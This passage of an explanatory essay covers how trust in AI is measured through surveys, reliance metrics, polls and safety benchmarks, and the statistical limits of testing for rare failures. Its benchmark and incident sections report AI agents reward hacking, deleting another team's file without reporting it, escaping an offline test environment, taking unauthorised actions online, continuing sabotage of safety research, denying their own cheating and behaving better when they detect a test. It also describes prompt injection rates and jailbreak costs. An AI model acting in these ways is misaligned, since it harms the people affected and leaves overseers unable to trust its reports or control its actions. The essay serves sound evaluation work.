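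The new scales also divide trust into different parts. Sun and colleagues found that benevolence and integrity together formed a separate factor. In the Chinese survey, both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with competence, and Lai and colleagues removed them. Lai and colleagues also list other scales from 2025 and 2026 that range from a single overall rating to eight dimensions. Factor analysis can only find patterns in answers to the questions researchers chose to ask, so it won't settle what trust consists of.

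Even a well-validated trust score is hard to interpret. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, how it differs from a 6, and whether the difference is as large as that between 4 and 5. Nobody has a tested formula that links such scores to the risk people would accept. A hospital can sensibly say that its nurses' average score fell after a software update, but it has no basis for deciding that 5.5 is high enough to start using a model.

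### Accepting advice and trusting it

Measuring behaviour avoids some of these problems, because a nurse either signs the draft or changes it. But people also rely on systems they don't trust, and she may sign because she would have written the same thing herself. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report an "agreement fraction", the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's advice. Researchers can't tell from this fraction why the person agreed or whether the advice was good.

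Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the hospital tests its model on a new task, deciding whether a patient is urgent, using 100 stored cases for which doctors have since established the answer. The model is right on 80 of them. Two nurses see its advice on every case and make the final decision.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
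| Accepts right advice (of 80 cases) | 76 | 72 |
| Accepts wrong advice (of 20 cases) | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement fraction | 92% | 76% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice accepted) | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice rejected) | 5% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 88 |

Nurse A "trusts" the model more, as measured by the agreement fraction. But she accepts wrong advice almost as readily as right advice (80% against 95%), and she makes 80 correct decisions, the same number the model would have got right without her. Nurse B accepts 90% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong advice, and she makes 88 correct decisions. Nurse A rejects right advice four fewer times than Nurse B and accepts wrong advice twelve more times, so she would be the better choice if rejecting right advice did more than three times as much harm as accepting wrong advice.

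These figures still don't separate relying on the model from happening to agree with it. To tell the two apart, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this design. Two measures use the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

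Suppose both nurses start with the same answers. They are wrong on 20 of the 80 cases the model gets right, and right on 18 of the 20 it gets wrong, so each would get 78 cases right alone. Nurse A switches to the model's answer on 16 of the 20 cases where only the model is right, and keeps her own on 4 of the 18 where only she is right. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 80% and her relative self-reliance is 22%. Nurse B switches on 12 of the 20 and keeps her own answer on 16 of the 18, which gives 60% and 89%. Nurse B accepted correct advice in 72 cases, but in 60 of them it matched her initial answer.

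All these measures except the agreement fraction require someone to know the right answers, so the hospital can calculate them for stored cases but seldom for a patient who is still waiting to be seen. The published experiments also differ from hospital conditions. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used simulated AI advice. Their results suggest that Nurse A's habit is hard to change by giving her more information. Neither showing the AI's uncertainty nor explaining its advice with examples had a clear effect on appropriate reliance, but making people think harder before they accepted advice did help.

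### What opinion polls ask about

A poll can reach people who have never used an AI system, but it has room for only a few questions, so the wording of each matters more. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally excited and concerned.

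A middle option like that one attracts many people who would otherwise have to take a side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings. In the Gallup poll, which offered a middle answer, the positive share was also only 9%. In all five, negative views outnumbered positive ones. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports an exception. In early October, 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Someone can have a favourable view of AI and still be more concerned than excited about its spread, so this result doesn't contradict Pew's.

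Neither question mentions the companies. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about them for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026): "How much confidence do you have in U.S ..." In a parallel question, Pew asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

| Subject of the question | Survey | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 9% more excited | 37% equally excited and concerned | 52% more concerned |
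| AI in general | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% favourable | | 45% unfavourable |
| US companies developing and using AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 8% a great deal or quite a bit of confidence | 25% some | 59% not too much or none |
| US government regulating AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5% a great deal or quite a bit of confidence | 20% some | 67% not too much or none |

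The gap between 46% and 8% is partly due to the different answer options in the rows. If "some" confidence counts as positive, the figure for companies is 33%. But other polls also suggest that people think less of the makers than of the technology. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the makers even less than AI itself. In the same month, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reported that AI companies and their leaders were disliked, but that many Americans said they used AI regularly, including for questions about health and household budgets.

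Pew's question also covers more than the frontier companies, because "U.S. companies" that use AI include banks and supermarkets. Some polls cover only the people in charge, such as YouGov's question from November about the leaders of major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece in Time, writes that most American voters do not trust such leaders to decide in society's best interests. That wording concerns benevolence, so a voter who thinks the leaders are highly competent could still answer no.

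Some questions, at the other extreme, are about one product that the respondent has chosen. The users who filled in PT-LLM-8 gave their own LLM average ratings of 5.9 to 7.9 out of 10, far more favorable than any result in the table except Navigator's. They were rating a tool they used almost daily or relied on heavily, and people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it. A company that quotes its users' ratings as evidence of public trust therefore leaves out most of the people who don't trust it.

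Combining these answers into a single figure for "trust in AI" would lose information. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative 2023 US survey that asked separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while those who trusted the companies or the technologies more were less likely to support it.

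### Random samples and volunteers

Pew's respondents belong to its American Trends Panel, a standing group that it recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random. This is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For a simple random sample of 5,119 people, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and it is somewhat larger after Pew weights the answers to match the population. People who decline to take part can still bias the result, but Pew can compare its sample with the census and correct for differences in characteristics such as age and education.

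A poll on a social media account gives no sound basis for estimating public trust, because the voters are whoever saw it and cared enough to vote. Suppose 40% of the public distrusts an AI company, and those people are six times as likely as everyone else to see the poll and vote. The poll will then show about 80% distrust, whether it gets 500 votes or 500,000.

Large collections of posts have the same weakness. Lai and colleagues supplemented their survey with 595,403 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, that matched a list of search terms. Over 20 months, discussion shifted from work and productivity towards education and emotional interaction, while the balance of positive and negative posts showed no systematic change. The posts are useful evidence of what people were discussing, but they provide little evidence of how many people trust AI, because most people never post about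 it. The data can also be swayed by single events, as when a burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 changed the make-up of that month's data.

The studies that validate trust scales also rely on volunteers, usually members of online panels who answer surveys for money. This is a serious problem if the average scores are quoted as public opinion, but less of one when the aim is to test whether items correlate or whether scores change when a system fails. The PT-LLM-8 sample had an average age of 29, and Yankouskaya and colleagues included only people who used an LLM frequently or relied on one.

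### Attitudes can change when the technology does not

Surveys are most useful when they repeat the same question to comparable people. Pew had also asked its questions about confidence in August 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% both times, while the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%. That rise may not have been caused by AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes a change in views of the government's ability to regulate AI, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The hospital could likewise give the three-item scale to the same nurses every month to see how a software update or a news story affects their trust.

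The experiments on trust scales show most clearly why the scores can't establish that trust is deserved. McGrath and colleagues' participants never used an AI system. They read a paragraph about an imaginary one, and trust scores were high when the description was favorable and low when it was unfavorable. Scharowski and colleagues used staged videos in which no pedestrian was ever in danger. In both cases the scale measured what people believed, as intended, and it would have done so equally well if a company's marketing department had written the paragraph.

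Users with long experience of a system have better grounds for their beliefs about it, but only about failures they can notice. Nurses who sign a model's drafts after a quick read may rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7 for months without noticing that it leaves out patients' allergies. Finding out whether that rating is justified requires testing the model itself.

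## Scoring a model's trustworthiness with benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers run on many models in the same way and grade by the same rules. The results depend heavily on choices its designers made before any model was tested.

### From a list of dimensions to one score

Benchmark makers first divide trustworthiness into dimensions, but there is no agreed list. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of ethical guidelines for AI. One review found only three common principles (accountability, privacy and fairness), while another arrived at ten, including collaboration and sharing. The European Commission's expert group settled on seven requirements, among them human oversight, transparency and accountability. Sending prompts to a model can't test all of these. Accountability, for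 example, depends on who is responsible for the model's mistakes.

TrustLLM, published in January 2024 by a large group of researchers led by Yue Huang and Lichao Sun, was one of the first broad benchmarks for the trustworthiness of language models. It proposed eight dimensions of trustworthiness and used more than 30 datasets to compare 16 models on six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It did not test the other two, transparency and accountability, which depend largely on the developer.

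Each dimension then needs test items and a way to grade the answers. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 prompts to test whether models will help with threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own set of four to seven yes-or-no questions for the grader. A hospital could grade its triage model's drafts in the same way, by asking whether the note mentions the allergy, whether it gives the dose the patient stated, and whether it adds anything the patient did not say. Graders have less to disagree about with such questions than with a mark out of ten, but whoever writes the questions still decides what counts as a failure.

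Small changes in procedure can make two versions of the same benchmark measure different things. HarmBench tests whether models refuse 400 kinds of harmful request, and software called a classifier labels each reply safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has results for 81 models from a version that makes each request directly. The original version disguised the requests with 16 methods of attack and used a different classifier. A model could do well on one version and badly on the other, and a company could truthfully report either result as the model's HarmBench score.

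Finally, the makers usually combine the scores into a weighted average:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

where each *s* is the score on one dimension and the weights *w* add up to 1. The choice of dimensions and weights can matter more than the choice of model. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best. The domains differed far more. The 20 models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. If misinformation counted for three quarters of a two-part score and privacy and impersonation for one quarter, the average model would get 78%. With the weights the other way round, it would get 42%.

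### How benchmarks wear out

TrustLLM's scores are now mostly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. One of its best-known findings was that a small version of Llama 2 refused 57% of harmless prompts. XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, tests for the same fault by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The lab also marks HarmBench as saturated.

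The lab analyses both benchmarks with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that shows why this happens. It gives the probability that a model passes an item as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. Suppose one model has an ability of 5 and another an ability of 6. On an item of difficulty 0 they pass 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so even several hundred such items would barely tell them apart. On an item of difficulty 5 they pass 50% and 73% of the time. A benchmark therefore needs harder items as models improve, and a score from the new items can't be compared directly with a score from the old ones.

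TrustLLM also found that proprietary models mostly did better than open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That gap was still visible in late 2026, with exceptions. The biggest change has been in how people use models. TrustLLM appeared before companies commonly let models work for hours as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools, and its six dimensions measure little of how models behave in that role.

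### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The newest composite score still focuses on refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December, with results for 56 models. The index combines the company's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse when prompts use common methods of getting around refusals.

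If a benchmark counted only refusals, a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but be useless. A triage model, for instance, must not refuse to summarise an interview with a patient who has taken an overdose. Artificial Analysis therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

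The type of average matters as well as the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary weighted average gives 70% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 30% to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 70, and a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones would score 70.5. The index would barely distinguish the first model, which is useless, from the second, which is dangerous. A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low, would give the useless model zero.

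The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns: offensive hacking, self-harm, the sexual exploitation of children, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. These omissions make the index easier to defend but less useful to the hospital, whose main worries include the privacy of its recordings.

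The index's scores can also reflect filters outside the models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a separate filter may block a request before the model answers it, but it runs open-weight models itself without such filters. Testing without filters is realistic for attackers, who can download an open-weight model and leave the filter off. But a hospital that ran an open-weight model behind its own filter could get better refusals than the index suggests.

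The Safety Index measures refusal and how robust that refusal is. It doesn't measure honesty or calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Artificial Analysis tests for hallucination, when a model makes things up, in a separate Decision Index. That index also includes questions that a model may decline to answer, and checks whether its decisions stay the same when the options are reworded or reordered. These tests are closer to the hospital's needs, because a triage model will have many more opportunities to invent a symptom than to help build a weapon.

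### Gray Swan's tests of how agents behave

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on the same day by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers more of trustworthiness, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. It tests refusal and robustness by measuring how well safeguards against chemical and biological misuse hold up. It also tests for sycophancy, a failure of honesty in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Its reward hacking benchmark tests conduct as an agent by counting how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

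*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test in which Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeating each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

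| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Only the large differences are informative. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test gives little reason to prefer it to a Gemini 4 model that cheated in 8.0% of runs. It gives a strong reason to prefer either model to Gemini 3.8 Flash for unsupervised work of this kind. A score applies to one version of a model and not to the whole brand, since Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

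Models rank differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, two Gemini 4 models did best. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% and 2.5% for those two models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

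That last figure is high partly because it covers 15 attacks. If each attack were equally likely to work and independent of the others, 94.3% over 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% for one. Gray Swan's headline figures for chemical and biological misuse are for a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse failed in 1.4% of attempts. On the same assumptions, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Someone comparing scores therefore has to check how many attempts each one allows.

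In July, the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

### Why refusal says little about an unsupervised agent

In a refusal test, the request is harmful and the model passes by declining it. An agent usually gets a harmless request and does any harm in a step that nobody asked for. The agent that deleted another team's file had no reason to refuse its task, because freeing up storage is a reasonable request. Similarly, if the hospital told an agent to clear the backlog of unsigned triage notes before the shift changes, the agent could falsely mark them all as reviewed. A model with a perfect refusal score might do this, since refusal tests don't include cases like it.

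*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack that turned out to come from OpenAI's models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and, Faisal reports, broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Nobody had asked them to attack a company. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents powered by both companies' models had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

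Newer models from the same two companies lead Gray Swan's table. The models may have improved, or the 25 scenarios may not include the situations in which they misbehave, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Trustworthiness also includes an agent's honesty about what it has done. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The hospital could repair the damage if an agent admitted that it had marked notes as reviewed without a nurse reading them, but if the agent denied it, doctors would go on using the notes.

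Developers have started to report these qualities separately. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers unauthorised transactions, data loss and the circumvention of controls separately from answers to harmful requests. The two may still be related, since a developer that is careful about one may be careful about the other. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on Gray Swan's tests of chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. A hospital that wants to know how an agent behaves can also test that directly.

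Cheating is harder to grade than refusal, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and the step where it cheats can look like ordinary work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts the use of those loopholes but would miss other kinds of cheating.

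### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the hospital has scores out of 100 for two models on three dimensions. The scores are invented.

| | Refusal | Honesty | Conduct as an agent | Total if refusal counts 60% and the others 20% each | Total if refusal counts 20% and the others 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 82 | 70 | 88 | 80 |
| Model B | 78 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 86 |

Model A scores six points higher than Model B with one set of weights and six points lower with the other. If honesty and conduct split the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when refusal counts for 40%. A company offering a chatbot to the public, where some users will ask for help with crimes, could reasonably give refusal more weight than that and choose Model A. The hospital has good reason to give refusal less weight and choose Model B, because its users are nurses and its model will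 work with little supervision.

The weights would not matter if one model were better on every dimension, but readers cannot tell whether it is when a publisher gives only the total score.

Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not give the dimensions equal influence. If every model scores between 95 and 99 on refusal but between 40 and 95 on conduct, a plain average will rank the models almost entirely by conduct. Publishers can rescale the scores so that each dimension has a similar spread, but then a two-point difference in refusal may affect the ranking as much as a 25-point difference in conduct.

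Rankings in use are sensitive to this too. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index that gives models letter grades, and the totals it lists are plain averages of three subscores. GPT-5.4 scores 60, 100 and 64, for a total of 75, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 51, 96 and 71, for a total of 73. If the last subscore counted double, Gemini 3.1 Pro would lead by 72.25 to 72. Both models get a B either way, so the letter grades are more stable than the ranking, but they also don't show the nine-point gap on the first subscore.

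### Who is entitled to choose the weights

Weights express how bad one kind of failure is compared with another, which no experiment can determine. Papademas and colleagues try to make the assessment less subjective with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. They represent the requirements for trustworthy AI and their components as a network and use the algorithm to calculate how trust spreads through it. This makes the calculation consistent, but someone still has to judge which components the network contains and how they connect before the algorithm runs.

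Those who will be harmed by the failures, or someone who answers to them, are best entitled to choose. For omissions in triage notes, that means the hospital, preferably with its patients' representatives involved. Nurses can say how much time a needless refusal wastes, but patients have more at stake if a draft leaves out an allergy.

The hospital has no such right to decide how much help with biological weapons is acceptable, because most of the possible victims are not its patients. Governments should set such limits. EuroSafeAI draws its dimensions partly from the requirements of the EU's AI Act, so they have a better claim to represent the public than a private company's preferences do. But a law that requires both accuracy and human oversight doesn't specify how many points of accuracy are worth one point of oversight.

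Companies whose models will be scored have the weakest claim to choose which harms an index covers. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its Safety Index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and its industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. There is no sign that the two companies steered the index in their own favour, and few people would object to the harms it covers. The choice will be more contentious if later versions add bias and manipulation, where different answers would suit different companies. A publisher can avoid much of the problem by releasing the score for each dimension and letting readers apply their own weights.

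### What the scores are good for, and how they go wrong

The best argument for standard benchmarks is that without them, readers often cannot compare two models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate the most advanced models by March 2024. Developers chose which ones to report. Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. Other researchers can repeat a test like that when a new version comes out, and most objections to method could not explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% in Gray Swan's results.

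Publishing scores may also push developers to improve. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. But developers can also train models specifically to score well on the test. A benchmark should encourage developers to train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a model may learn the form of the test items instead of the intended behaviour, so that it refuses a familiar wording and complies with a new one. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

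A model's score can rise without anyone intending it if test items appear in its training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include items from public benchmarks. Scale AI, which created FORTRESS, has written more than 1,010 prompts for it and published 500, which makes it possible to compare a model's results on public and private prompts. If a model refused 95% of the public prompts but only 80% of equally difficult private ones, it would probably have learned from the public set.

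Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark items private, which protects them from this problem but means outsiders can't judge whether each item is fair and have to rely more on the company. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the lowest rates of cheating in the tracker. All of this is a good reason for someone with no ties to the companies to repeat the tests, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

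Agreement between FORTRESS and the Safety Index adds little evidence for either, because the index contains a version of FORTRESS. The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of behavior, and adding more of the same kind does not widen it. Even if the Safety Index and Gray Swan's misuse tests both showed that a model refuses to help with chemical weapons, the hospital would still have to compare the model's drafts with its own recordings to find out how often the model omits an allergy.

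## What tests cannot show about rare or concealed failures

If a hospital compares its model's drafts with the recordings and finds no omissions, the model may still be unsafe. The sample may have been too small to include a rare omission, or the model may have detected the test and omitted less than it does on the ward. A larger sample makes the hospital less likely to miss a rare failure, but it doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

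### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a model fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

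$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean notes, the ward can put the omission rate below about 1 in 100. To put it below one in a million, the ward would need about 3 million clean notes, which would take 41 years at 200 notes a day. Failures that rare still matter to a large AI company. If its agents carry out ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day.

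To show that a model meets the hospital's own standard, fewer than one omission in 1,000 notes, a test needs 3,000 notes with no omissions. But a model that omits a critical fact in 1 note in 2,000 meets the standard and would still fail that test about 78% of the time. With 20,000 notes, the hospital could accept up to 12 omissions and still conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same model would then pass 79% of the time, but someone would have to compare every draft with its recording for 100 days.

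*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robotics. Robots had to complete an exam of 100 attempts without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass such an exam 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass 5% of the time. After retesting four borderline cases on 300 new layouts, the researchers concluded that one skill had probably failed the exam by chance.

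A published failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials, since one failure in 300 also rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that repeated attempts at one task can't simply be counted as independent trials. Having a model draft one patient's note 300 times would reveal little about how it handles 300 different patients.

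### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing two hypotheses, that a model fails at a given rate and that it fails half as often. Her example test has 520 prompts, the same number as the public benchmark AdvBench. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower one. Someone who had thought them equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of only about 7%. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

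Benchmarks of ordinary size are useful for measuring common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. Kaur calculates that if the higher of two possible failure rates were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure could not halve the odds that it was the true rate.

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can provide more evidence without more trials. Suppose an attack draws harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be when testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. In one study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in any model it tested. But when it placed the models partway through an act of sabotage, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7%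 of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time.

The hospital could similarly test its model on recordings in which patients mention an allergy in passing. This test would quickly distinguish a model that often omits such details from one that rarely does, but it wouldn't show how many omissions to expect on a normal day.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing could not establish a failure rate that low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify AI agents, still cites them on the number of trials needed.

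One of their results concerns a system that has run for *t* hours without failing. Someone who began with no view about its failure rate *λ*, and so treated all rates as equally plausible, would now give each rate a weight of *te*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. The chance that the system runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t} \, e^{-\lambda t} \, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

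A year without failure therefore justifies only 50% confidence that the next year will also be free of failures. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or a mathematical proof about the program. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence valuable, but saw no way to use it to justify a figure of one in a billion.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year and also examined a possible shortcut. If separate teams write two versions of a program, each version fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million uses. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at such low failure rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

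Their objection also applies to the common practice of having one AI model monitor another. The hospital's triage model and a second model that checks its notes may both mishear the same accents. If the triage model omits an allergy in 1 note in 1,000 and the second model misses half of those omissions, 1 note in 2,000 will have an undetected omission. The hospital might expect only one in a million if it assumed that the second model missed 1 omission in 1,000.

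### When use does not resemble the test

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the model's real work. Engineers can come close to a fair sample for an aircraft controller because they know roughly what speeds, altitudes and weather it will encounter. Nobody has a comparable description of a general-purpose agent's work. Its users invent new tasks, the websites and tools it uses change, and attackers search for inputs that make it fail.

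A change in the mix of cases can invalidate a bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose a triage model omits a critical fact in 1 note in 100 when the patient speaks through an interpreter, and in 1 note in 10,000 otherwise. In a hospital where 5% of patients use interpreters, the overall rate is about 1 in 1,700, which meets the standard. In a hospital where 40% do, it is about 1 in 250. Even a large, well-run test at the first hospital could therefore underestimate the failure rate at the second.

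Evaluators testing agents also have to decide what counts as one trial. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in a 500-step task. A test of short tasks could easily miss this risk.

### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models as agents in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

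Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol's one run out of 35 is 3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 15%. The intervals are inferences from the observed counts about what would happen in further runs, and they assume that every run was an independent repetition under the same conditions.

The runs did not meet that assumption. Some agents found and reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online. This dependence between runs makes the interval too narrow. If the 43 runs contained only as much information as 17 independent ones, for example, the interval would be about 8% to 44%. The instructions for some runs also contained errors that seemed to rule out any permitted solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in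 seven of the ten runs in which it received faulty instructions, a count separate from the nine. An average over faulty and sound runs may not describe either kind well.

Even a correct interval would apply only to this setup. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity because it wanted to find out the most the models could do. It warns that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so 21% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for its customers.

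The test does prove that the behaviour is possible, since one clear case is enough to show that. A clean result would have proved much less. If Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 runs, its failure rate under the same conditions could still, by the rule of three, have been as high as 7%.

### When a model recognises the test

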